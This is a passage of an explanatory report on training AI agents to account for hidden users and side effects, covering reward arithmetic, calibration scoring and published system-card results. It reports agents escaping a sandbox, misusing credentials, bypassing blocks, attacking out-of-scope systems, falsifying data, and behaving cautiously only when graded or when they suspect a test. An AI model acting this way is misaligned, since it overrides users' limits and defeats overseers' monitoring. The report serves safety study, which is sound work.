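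In a later experiment, Anthropic took a checkpoint from partway through training, which averaged about 5.2 on the bias scale, and trained it further with more alignment environments. The resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers removing the environments a mistake. Their absence may not explain the whole difference, because the released model's training had also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

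## Can training reward an agent for allowing for the unseen?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, and most practice tasks score only the result the user asked for. Anthropic made one model's reasoning less biased by adding practice tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Rewarding an agent for allowing for people and rules it cannot see is harder, because the grader has to detect harm that the agent's tool responses don't show.

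### What ordinary practice leaves out

A typical practice task for a coding agent consists of a folder of files and a set of automatic tests. Nobody else works in the folder, and no accounts department reads its files each quarter. An agent that deletes a file it should have kept loses points only if a test depends on that file.

Other practice environments have the same gap. *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. An agent succeeds in ALFWorld if it reaches the goal within a limited number of steps, so one that left every cupboard open would score as well as one that closed them.

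Training can also change habits that are not part of the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a trait that has no effect on the reward. The trait spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was less common among them. Asking questions could decline in the same way if agents that stop to ask run out of steps more often, even though no rule penalises questions.

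### When asking pays

Suppose that finishing a task earns 1, but a run that breaks something unseen scores −9 instead. Asking first always avoids the damage and still lets the agent finish, but it costs 0.1. If p is the chance of damage, acting without asking earns on average

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p

and asking earns 0.9. Acting blindly therefore pays whenever p is below 1 per cent.

| Training tasks | Average score without asking | Average score with asking | What the agent learns |
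|---|---|---|---|
| Damage possible in 0.5% of tasks, grader notices all of it | 0.95 | 0.90 | Never to ask |
| Damage possible in 5% of tasks, grader notices all of it | 0.50 | 0.90 | To ask |
| Damage possible in 5% of tasks, grader notices a tenth of it | 0.95 | 0.90 | Never to ask |

In the last row, the grader scores most of the damaging runs as successes. The agent gets the same scores as in the first row, although it does ten times as much damage.

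A trainer who doesn't know how often damage is possible in real work should include too many practice tasks where it is possible rather than too few. An agent trained with damage possible in 5 per cent of tasks learns to ask, and if the real rate is 0.5 per cent, it loses 0.05 per task on needless questions. An agent trained at 0.5 per cent learns not to ask, and if the real rate is 5 per cent, it loses 0.4 per task.

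The trainer could also make up for missed damage with a larger penalty. If the grader notices a tenth of the damage and the rate is 5 per cent, asking has a higher expected reward than not asking when noticed damage scores below −19. If the grader notices only a hundredth, the score has to be below −199. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training itself can reduce detection, because an agent that gets more reward when it escapes an imperfect monitor gets better at escaping it.

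Baum's analysis also suggests how training could produce the biased reasoning seen in Mythos 5. An agent that convinces itself that nobody uses a volume doesn't ask, and so avoids the 0.1 deduction for asking. If the grader usually misses the damage, that agent scores better than one that reasons carefully, even though the grader never looks at the reasoning. This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish what happened in Mythos 5's training.

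### How a training method can hide the stakes

The table assumes that training finds whatever behaviour has the highest average score. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), may not. It has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, the strength of the push is

(score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

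Suppose one attempt in a group of eight asks first and the other seven do not. In a task with a hidden user, the seven score −9 and the one that asks scores 0.9, so the formula gives the one that asks an advantage of +2.65. In a harmless task, the seven score 1 and the one that asks scores 0.9, so its advantage is −2.65. Asking gains 9.9 points in the first task and loses only 0.1 in the second, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the two advantages equal in size.

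If 5 per cent of the tasks have a hidden user and the agent can't tell which, then for every push towards asking there are 19 equally strong pushes against it. The agent will learn not to ask, even though asking has the higher average score. It would learn to ask only if more than half of the tasks had a hidden user. Without the division, the push is about +8.66 in a task with a hidden user and −0.09 in a task without one, so the agent learns to ask even at 5 per cent. Removing the penalty for questions would also help, because asking would no longer lower the score in harmless tasks, but then nothing would discourage needless questions.

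Training can also reinforce asking only if the agent already asks sometimes. If a model asks in 1 per cent of its attempts, about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain a question. About 4 groups in 1,000 contain both a question and a hidden user. Each of Wang and colleagues' training runs, with 16 groups at each of 150 steps, would include about nine such groups. A trainer may therefore need to show the model examples of good questions before reinforcement learning begins.

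### Scoring stated confidence

A trainer can ask a model how likely it is to be right and score the answer with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest probability gets the best average score. The best-known is the Brier score. If the model states a confidence q, the penalty is (q − 1)² when it is right and q² when it is wrong. When its true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

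(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can change only the first term, which is zero when q equals p.

Used alone, this rule is easy to game, because a model can avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer. If the model's stated confidence matches its probability p of being correct, its average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right.

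Not every proper scoring rule works here. Under the logarithmic rule, a model that states confidence q is penalised by −ln q when it is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. Even with the extra 1 for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores higher on average than an honest answer with less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions, each of which needed facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to judge whether it was missing something. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards and 0.03 with the Brier term. Accuracy hardly changed, at 63.0 and 62.1 per cent respectively.

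On six other sets of questions, ordinary training increased the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the Brier term reduced it to 0.21. Even with that improvement, a model whose confidence is off by an average of 21 percentage points on unfamiliar material is a poor judge of whether a deletion is safe. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty helped much less, reducing its error on the original kind of question from 0.37 to 0.34.

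Researchers continue to vary the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares the Brier reward with one based on entropy.

All of these rewards concern answers to questions. An agent about to delete a volume would instead have to forecast the chance of harming somebody, and the Brier score barely penalises an agent for ignoring rare harms. If 0.5 per cent of deletions do harm, an agent that always states zero scores on average only 0.000025 worse per deletion than one that states 0.5 per cent. Such a small difference will barely affect training, so the trainer would have to include more harmful cases or give the forecast far more weight.

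Another weakness is that useful forecasts score only slightly better than empty hedging. If 5 per cent of deletions do harm, an agent that says "5 per cent" before every one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which volumes to check. Suppose that half of the volumes carry a 10 per cent risk and the rest carry none. An agent that can tell them apart has an average Brier penalty of 0.045, against 0.0475 for the agent that always says "5 per cent".

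An honest forecast also has to affect what the agent does. Mythos 5 put a 5 per cent chance on its target being real and continued. A harness could require the agent to ask a question whenever its forecast is above 1 per cent, but this gives the agent a reason to lie. If it states zero when it believes 5 per cent, it avoids the 0.1 penalty for asking and adds only 0.0025 to its average Brier penalty. The trainer therefore has to score any damage the agent does as well as its forecast.

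### Paying for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain overconfident answers by comparing models with students in an exam. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing can only help. When they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew it, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent's changes to software work.

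They propose that each question state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering then has an average score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a target of 90 per cent, the penalty is 9.

The example of the agent that can ask first has the same penalty for damage, yet that agent needs to be 99 per cent sure before it acts. This is because asking lets it finish the task and earn 0.9, whereas saying "I don't know" earns nothing. An agent should therefore be surer before it acts alone when help is easier to get.

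Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the target because otherwise no single model can be best, since a small hidden penalty favours bold models and a large one favours careful models. With a stated target, a grader can check whether the same model becomes more careful as the target rises. In a company, the target could vary by action, from low for drafting a memo to very high for deleting a volume.

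*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of their proposal for training rather than evaluation. Moderate rewards for answering "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

The size of the reward for declining to answer matters because a model can always choose to decline. If "I don't know" scores 0.5 and a wrong answer scores 0, a model with a 40 per cent chance of solving a problem will give up, even if trying would do no harm. The same reward for stopping would make an agent too cautious. To prevent this, the grader can reward stopping only when the task was impossible or unsafe, as Gao and colleagues did in scoring their ServiceNow agents.

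Kalai and colleagues also point out a limit that matters more for agents than for chatbots. Their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones, the definition ignores what the user meant. It would also ignore the accounts department's quarterly job that the prompt doesn't mention.

### Putting a price on checks and questions

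If each check reduces the reward a little, an agent should learn to check only when it needs to. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies this with a simple game. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows the probability that each box contains it. The agent can open a box to look, which multiplies its final reward by γ, or commit to a box. The best policy is to commit when one box has a probability above γ and otherwise to look in the most likely one. With γ = 0.9, an agent that is 95 per cent sure should commit, and one that is 60 per cent sure should look.

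A small language model could follow this policy when given the probabilities, but models did worse when they had to work them out themselves. In a more realistic task, an agent had to read a data file without knowing its separator, its quotation mark or how many lines to skip. The agent could get hints from the file's name, and the most likely value of each setting was right about 67 per cent of the time. If the three settings are independent, guessing the most likely value for each gets all three right about 30 per cent of the time. The agent could also test a setting or run its code to see whether it worked, but each test or run incurred a penalty.

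Ordinary reinforcement learning did not teach the agent the best balance, even though its training data showed how file names related to formats. Ding and colleagues trained a separate, very small model to estimate the probability of each format from the file name, and put its estimates in the agent's prompt. This improved the agent's choices, and reinforcement learning with the estimates in the prompt improved them further.

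They used a similar approach for factual questions that the agent could either answer from memory or look up. The model's confidence was badly wrong, with a calibration error of 0.618, but a simple correction fitted to past results reduced this to 0.029. Their explanation is that a model trained for a long time on such questions is more likely to memorise facts than to learn how reliable its own answers are.

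A company could provide the same kind of help from its own records. If they show that 5 per cent of volumes that looked idle turned out to have users, the harness can give the agent that figure, and training can concentrate on how to use it. These experiments show how to make an agent efficient with its checks, but a wrong choice in them did no damage and simply earned no reward. A company would also have to make training account for the losses that wrong choices cause other people.

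How the reward scores answers can also affect how much an agent checks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three scoring methods. Agents trained with the two that gave partial credit for words shared with the correct answer made fewer tool calls as their scores rose. Those rewarded only for an exact match kept making more. One possible reason is that partial credit makes a half-checked answer worth submitting.

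Questions to people need more care than searches, because a simulated user may be too helpful. If that user knows everything, an agent learns that asking the person who gave it the task is always enough, but a real engineer may know nothing about the quarterly job. If asking prevents only half of the damage, it earns 0.9 − 5p and is worthwhile only when p, the chance of damage, is above 2 per cent instead of 1. The simulated company therefore needs several people who know different things, so that an agent learns to ask somebody who is likely to know.

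Penalising each question discourages needless ones, but the agent can find other ways to exploit the reward. It might ask one enormous question that covers everything, or ask "Is it all right to proceed?" and treat any reply as permission. Ding and colleagues mention a research assistant that always asked a single round of clarifying questions, whatever the task. A trainer can test whether a question matters by replaying the run with the opposite answer. If the agent does the same thing after "accounts uses that volume" as after "nobody uses it", the question should get no reward.

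### Predicting what the environment will do

Wang and colleagues add two exercises to ordinary reinforcement learning. After each practice run, the agent learns to predict the next observation from the current one and the action, and to work out which action led from one observation to the next. Both exercises reuse the agent's existing runs, so they add little computation.

The method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 72.8 to 77.4 per cent on ALFWorld and from 56.8 to 67.0 per cent on WebShop. The ALFWorld gain is only slightly larger than the typical variation between training runs, but the method also improved results with a larger model and with a stronger training algorithm. In unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, the smaller model's success rate rose from 61.2 to 64.4 per cent. The researchers gradually reduced the weight of the exercises to zero because keeping it constant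 lowered WebShop success to 62.8 per cent.

These exercises teach an agent to predict only what it will see. When the ServiceNow agent assigns a fourth asset, a model can correctly predict "success" without learning anything about the employee's lower clearance. The exercise might even strengthen the agent's habit of treating a success message as the whole result. To teach the hidden effect, the trainer would have to make the agent predict changes in the underlying records.

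Agents trained this way also took fewer steps, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to less redundant exploration. Taking fewer steps is useful in a shop with no other customers, but in a company some of the steps that look redundant may protect other people. The experiments did not measure side effects.

The method is fairly safe from gaming because the exercises train the model to predict the results of actions without rewarding it for choosing predictable ones. If a trainer rewarded accurate predictions, an agent could get the reward by repeating actions whose results it already knew.

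### Grading on the state the agent cannot see

In a simulated company, the trainer can read the entire database even if the agent cannot. The grader can compare the records before and after each run and subtract points for harm that no tool response mentioned. The ServiceNow audit logs would work for this comparison, and OpenAI has trained models not to overwrite simulated user edits. Comparing records is the most direct way to raise the share of damage that the grader detects. At a 5 per cent rate of damage, raising that share from a tenth to 100 per cent is enough for asking to earn a higher reward than not asking.

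The missing paragraphs in Damani and colleagues' work are a small example of the same idea, since only the trainer knew what the model lacked. For an agent, a trainer could build pairs of tasks that look identical at first, except that nobody uses the idle volume in one and a quarterly job uses it in the other. Suppose deleting the volume scores 1 if it is unused and −9 if it is used, while leaving it alone scores 0 if it is unused and 1 if it is used. An agent that always deletes averages −4 across the pair, and one that never deletes averages 0.5. An agent that loses 0.1 for checking and then does the right thing scores 0.9 on each task, so checking first is better than always deleting or never deleting.

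Some of the other tasks should make checking pointless, for example by stating in the files that the volume is a temporary copy. Otherwise the agent may learn to check everything. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are recognisably harmless and the rest carry a 10 per cent risk. An agent that asks every time earns 0.9, but one that asks only in the risky half earns 0.95.

The grader also has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A hidden workflow may update a timestamp, notify a manager or remove somebody's laptop, and an agent that loses points for all three will avoid useful work. The grader should not penalise damage that no available check, question or reversible step could have prevented. If every way of doing the task carries the same risk, the penalty can only teach the agent to refuse.

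This method can't score what the simulation leaves out. If the simulation's builders never thought of a volume that holds another volume's backups, the full state will contain no such volume and the grader will find nothing wrong. Varying the workflows from task to task at least prevents the agent from memorising one company's rules, and encourages it to learn how to look for them.

### Caution shown only to the grader

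An agent might learn to be careful only when it thinks that somebody is scoring care. Suppose that damage is possible in 5 per cent of tasks, but the grader looks for it in only a tenth of the practice environments. If the agent can recognise those environments, it can ask there and act blindly everywhere else. Its average score is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.99

An agent that always asks earns 0.90, and one that never asks earns 0.95. Training therefore favours an agent that is cautious only in front of the grader, which still does damage in 4.5 per cent of all tasks. Baum argues more generally that models that can recognise alignment training can learn to respect safety rules only during that training.

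In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave according to what they think a grader wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that graders prefer one style of code and users or developers prefer another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it thinks the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

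Later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The researchers found the same pattern with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completion, while the early version's behaviour depended on this much less. An agent's promise to ask before deleting could depend just as much on what it believes the grader rewards.

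To check the method, the researchers applied it to a model that others had trained to cheat for reward. Its tendency to side with the grader, measured as the difference between the two copies, was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But the result for o3 may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect when it tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

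More varied training may make the problem worse rather than solve it. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a mathematical toy model, hypothesises that more varied training makes a model more likely to start reasoning about its reward.

Suppose a trainer can run 10,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, the agent gets 10,000 chances to learn its rules. If they are spread over 100 environments, the agent gets only 100 chances in each, but it still practises asking "What will the grader check?" in all 10,000. In the toy model, enough variety can make thinking about reward dominant even when it starts out rare, provided it gives an initial advantage and carries over between environments at least as well as local skills do. The model assumes, unrealistically, that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not help an agent that is thinking about reward. Apollo Research's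 *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help researchers test such arguments.

Asking "Who else relies on this?" also works in many environments. Varied training could favour it for the same reason, provided that the grader catches the damage in all those environments. If the grader catches it in only a few recognisable environments, asking "What will the grader check?" is the better strategy for the agent. It therefore makes sense to score hidden damage across ordinary coding, office and research tasks rather than in a separate set of safety exercises.

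Højmark's method could also show which of the two habits an agent has learned. One copy of the agent would learn that graders reward speed and users want it to ask questions. The other would learn that graders reward questions and users want speed. If only the second copy stops to ask before deleting the volume, the agent is being cautious to satisfy the grader.

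## What do developers ask of their models, and what has training achieved?

Before a developer can reward an agent for allowing for what it cannot see, it has to decide how the agent should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents on how their models should behave, including when they act on incomplete information. OpenAI has also published nearly a year of test scores for agents that share a workspace with other people. Most of the scores have improved, though agents still respect stated limits more reliably than limits they have to infer.

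### A rule about side effects and a trait of character

The October 2025 Model Spec tells an agent to pursue goals only within a scope it shares with the user. The scope covers the subgoals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop for approval. A side effect here is anything the person in charge did not authorise and probably would not want. The agent should minimise side effects and make its changes easy to reverse, for example by backing up a file before editing it.

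Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character. It says that Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or see the wider situation, and so may need to be unusually cautious when the stakes are high. It describes Claude as a newcomer to the world, and asks it to be humble about how much it can see and careful with things it cannot replace. On long tasks, it advises Claude to look for ways to ask questions without stopping work, and says that the best time to wait for a person is usually just before a destructive action.

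Suppose an agent is about to delete the idle storage volume, which holds another volume's only backups. A rule against unwanted side effects does little if the agent hasn't thought of the backups, because it sees no side effect to avoid. The advice to keep changes reversible still helps, since it doesn't depend on knowing what could go wrong. The trait Anthropic describes applies more directly, because the agent knows that it did not create the volume and could not recreate its contents, which is reason enough to be careful. The trait also protects more people, because OpenAI defines side effects by what the person in charge would want, and that definition protects the accounts department only if the engineer would object to harming it.

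However, a rule is easier to train, because a grader can count unrequested changes but cannot measure humility this way. Writing a norm down also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real. Five months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which explained away the evidence that its targets were real.

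### Training with a user who keeps editing

OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits that a user had made while the models were working. In response, OpenAI added a simulated user to reinforcement learning, according to its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). The simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked on a task, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them.

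This gives an agent practice in sharing a workspace, which ordinary coding tasks don't provide. It is still easier than the quarterly job, because the model can see the user's edits in the files. A model can also earn the reward every time by never reverting anything. OpenAI later closed this loophole with an exercise in which the model must undo its own changes at the end of a long piece of work while leaving the simulated user's changes alone (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

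The table shows the results up to April 2026, including those from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The first column of scores comes from a general test of whether models avoid destructive actions, and the other two come from a harder test in which the model has to undo its own work.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Kept the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
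| GPT-5-Codex | 66% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 75% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% | 9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | 18% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 52% | 57% |

The largest rise in the general score, from 76 to 88 per cent, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. Training may not account for the whole rise because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had also added instructions to its command-line tool telling the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI later confirmed that it had tested models earlier than GPT-5.6 with extra cautionary prompts.

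GPT-5.3-Codex also shows how narrow an improvement can be. It was much better than its predecessor at leaving a user's edits alone during ordinary coding. But when it had to undo its own changes, it kept the user's work in only 8 per cent of cases, down from 18. Training it not to revert edits evidently did not teach it to distinguish its own work from the user's. GPT-5.4, which was trained to undo its own work, kept the user's work in 53 per cent of cases.

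Most of GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 was in undoing its own work. When a perfect result requires keeping the user's work, the share of cases in which the model kept that work but failed to undo its own properly fell from about 35 per cent to about 5 per cent. The share in which the user lost something fell only from 47 to 43 per cent. These tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary work should be far lower.

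GPT-5.5 had the best general score in the series, but it looked worse when OpenAI had it continue real coding sessions that its staff had started. It was more likely than GPT-5.4 to ignore the user's limits on what it could change, to take action when the user had only asked a question, and to treat existing work as its own, which is the mistake that training with the simulated user was supposed to remove. Nearly all of this misbehaviour was minor, and the rate of severe misbehaviour was 0.01 per cent for both models.

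### Persistence in GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 Sol overreached more often than GPT-5.5, as in the case of the three virtual machines. OpenAI suspects this was partly due to greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use widely. Telling the model to keep going in the system prompt made the problem worse. Persistence also lets a model finish hard tasks, but training for it may make an agent less likely to stop at an obstacle.

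The overwriting test does not show whether Sol had become less careful with other people's work. Sol scored five percentage points lower than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had by then stopped relying on the extra prompts. In runs that left the changes intact, Sol completed the task correctly 53 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 50 per cent. Differences this small could easily come from a change in the set-up, and GPT-5.5's own score had fallen by two points since April.

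After the file deletions in July, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 further safety training, as Daily News reported. Measuring the effect of that training would require results from the same test before and after it. The next model provides only indirect evidence, because OpenAI changed so much else.

### Half as many serious flags

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes changes throughout training, from the mix of text in the first stage to the grading in reinforcement learning. The model trained on many varied examples of how the Model Spec applies in practice, including what common sense requires of an agent. It also lost reward for cheating and unauthorised actions in many kinds of task. OpenAI has not separated the effects of these changes.

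OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks, using the same kind of simulation it had used to compare Sol with GPT-5.5. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's, or about one in 1,600 and one in 740. Astra's rate was 53 per cent lower, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rounds to half. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and if the two counts are independent, the true reduction is probably between about 30 and 70 per cent.

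The serious cases that remained were mostly failures to respect someone's authority. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra extracted the service's secret token and used it to read messages in Slack, a workplace chat program, without asking. In another, an application blocked Astra from adding test users to a workspace, so Astra wrote them directly into the database. Minor flags also fell, from 19.5 to 13.6 per cent of tasks, but Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

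Some of the improvement might reflect more misbehaviour going undetected. OpenAI identifies misbehaviour in this simulation by judging the model's chain of thought, and it found that Astra's chain of thought is less revealing than Sol's. Astra writes fewer incriminating things and has more control over what it writes. A monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions from the commands alone, so this matters most in subtle cases, such as when a model hides its doubts about whether a volume is in use.

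Astra's reasoning also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but the exclusion could not account for suspicions that a model did not write down.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more cautious. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Apollo had only three days to test, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

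### Did unintended computer use fall from 22.0 to 2.4 per cent?

OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that unintended behaviour during computer use fell from 22.0 per cent with Sol to 2.4 per cent with Astra, but the system card gives different figures.

| Source and set-up | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, without extra protections | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Announcement, with automatic review of actions | 4.3% | 1.8% |
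| System card, without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| System card, with the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The figures are compatible. OpenAI used a simple research harness for the announcement so that it could include other companies' models, and explains that its more complex production harness can give different error rates. The confirmation policy is a set of instructions on when the model must get the user's approval, for example before some purchases and messages. It applies by default, so the relevant change for users is from 8.0 to 3.0 per cent, a little less than a threefold improvement, rather than the ninefold one in the announcement.

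The tasks are well suited to testing how agents handle unseen facts and permissions. They use realistic email, sales and project-management programs, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, and each can be completed safely. An agent could score well by doing nothing, because the scores count only bad outcomes. Astra probably did not do this, since it also scored higher than Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of completing work on a computer.

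Written instructions alone, in the form of the confirmation policy, reduced Sol's overall rate of bad outcomes by more than half. Its unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent of cases, and its destructive actions fell from 2.9 per cent to zero, matching Astra without the policy. But Astra without the policy still had fewer bad outcomes overall than Sol with it, so training added something that the instructions did not, probably in cases that the policy did not clearly cover.

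### Stated limits and implied ones

Tests that OpenAI built after Astra's training are better evidence that its caution carries over to new situations. In one, a second model has just blocked an action as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs and Astra never did. In another, the agent meets a warning in its environment, such as an "access denied" error, and has to infer that it should not look for another way in. Sol looked for one in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent.

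OpenAI also set some extremely difficult hacking exercises in which the agent could cheat by breaking into a nearby system that was not its target and stealing the answer. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the nearby system in 55 per cent of cases, while Astra never tried, although it solved only 1.3 per cent of the exercises legitimately. OpenAI's figure for Sol was 48 per cent in the announcement and 60 per cent after a later revision of the test. Sol attacked far more often than Astra in all three versions, but outsiders can't determine the exact difference.

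The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra carried out attacks outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. In the scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues used, Astra tried to deliver harmful code more often than Sol did. So despite its perfect score on OpenAI's planted temptation, Astra does not do better than Sol in every situation with an unstated limit.

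In a subset of runs likely to provoke such attacks, Astra always considered scope in its reasoning, yet it often exceeded the intended limits anyway. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81 per cent of cases, but in 27 per cent it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after recognising them as automated. An agent that behaves like this has learned to ask for permission but not to wait for an answer from someone who can give it. Astra also often suspected, correctly, that the environment was simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions.

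Astra improved more clearly at reporting what it could not check. OpenAI gave models questions that would normally require a search, but made the search tool unavailable. In its later figures, Sol failed to mention the missing tool in 77.8 per cent of its final answers and Astra in 1.6 per cent. Someone told that the agent could not search knows to look elsewhere. However, this is the easiest kind of missing information to report, because unlike an incomplete search, a missing tool is obvious to the agent.

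### Instructions forgotten on long tasks

The longer a task lasts, the more chances an agent has to lose sight of a limit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff told the model to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, but contributors to the public project it was working on were instructed to post theirs on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, which blocked outside access, and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they reached the sandbox's limits.

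After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this skill produced a model that stayed aligned for longer, but it gives no figures. OpenAI also introduced new tests based on the incidents and a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it, so it is unclear how much the memory training contributed to the absence of serious problems in the first weeks after access resumed.

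It is also unclear whether forgetting caused the GitHub post. The model may have remembered both instructions and followed the wrong one. Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder about scope only a few turns after receiving it, when the words were still in its context. Training a model to recall an instruction is useful, but the model must also give it enough weight when the instruction gets in the way of the task.

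OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases with its new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it had no effect because it timed out. If OpenAI based its rating on the outcome, the rating understates the danger of the model's decision to run the command.

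A harness can also help when an agent forgets. In Codex, Astra can keep notes when its context fills up and search the earlier text, instead of relying on a series of summaries. OpenAI introduced this because each summary can lose details. The agent can then still find an instruction that a summary leaves out, but only if it searches for it.

OpenAI also studied long work through a new product, Dots, which are always-on agents, powered by Astra, that handle one job after another for the same user. In one test, OpenAI changed an agent's environment partway through a task, for example by withdrawing a permission. The agents responded properly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly. The four failures involved some ambiguity about the limits.

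In a second test, the agent did a series of related tasks in the same workspace. Its authority often changed between tasks without notice, so it had to work out the limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. There were no severe violations, but moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, appeared in 8.6 per cent of seven-task series and 19.7 per cent of twelve-task series. If every task carried the same risk, the rate for the longer series would have been only about 14 per cent, so the agents may get worse at keeping each task's limits separate as a series goes on. However, OpenAI does not give the number of series, so the difference could be noise.

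### Teaching cases and teaching reasons

If a developer can't list every limit, a model has to apply what it learned from some cases to others. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models and a test made of fictional dilemmas. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits. When they trained a model on the quite different task of advising people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell almost to zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the constitution also helped.

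GPT-5.3-Codex had a problem much like that of the model trained on the test cases. It had been rewarded for leaving a user's edits alone, and it left them alone in the situation it had practised, but it still destroyed the user's work when it had to undo its own. A model that had learned the reason for the rule, which is that somebody else may depend on work the model did not create, might have followed it in both situations. OpenAI's use of varied examples to teach Astra the Model Spec is a step towards this kind of learning.

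A model reading about one of those ethical dilemmas can tell that there is something to think about, but an agent that lists an idle volume and deletes it may not see a dilemma, in which case it never applies its good reasons. The agent would also need the habit of asking who else might rely on something before changing it.

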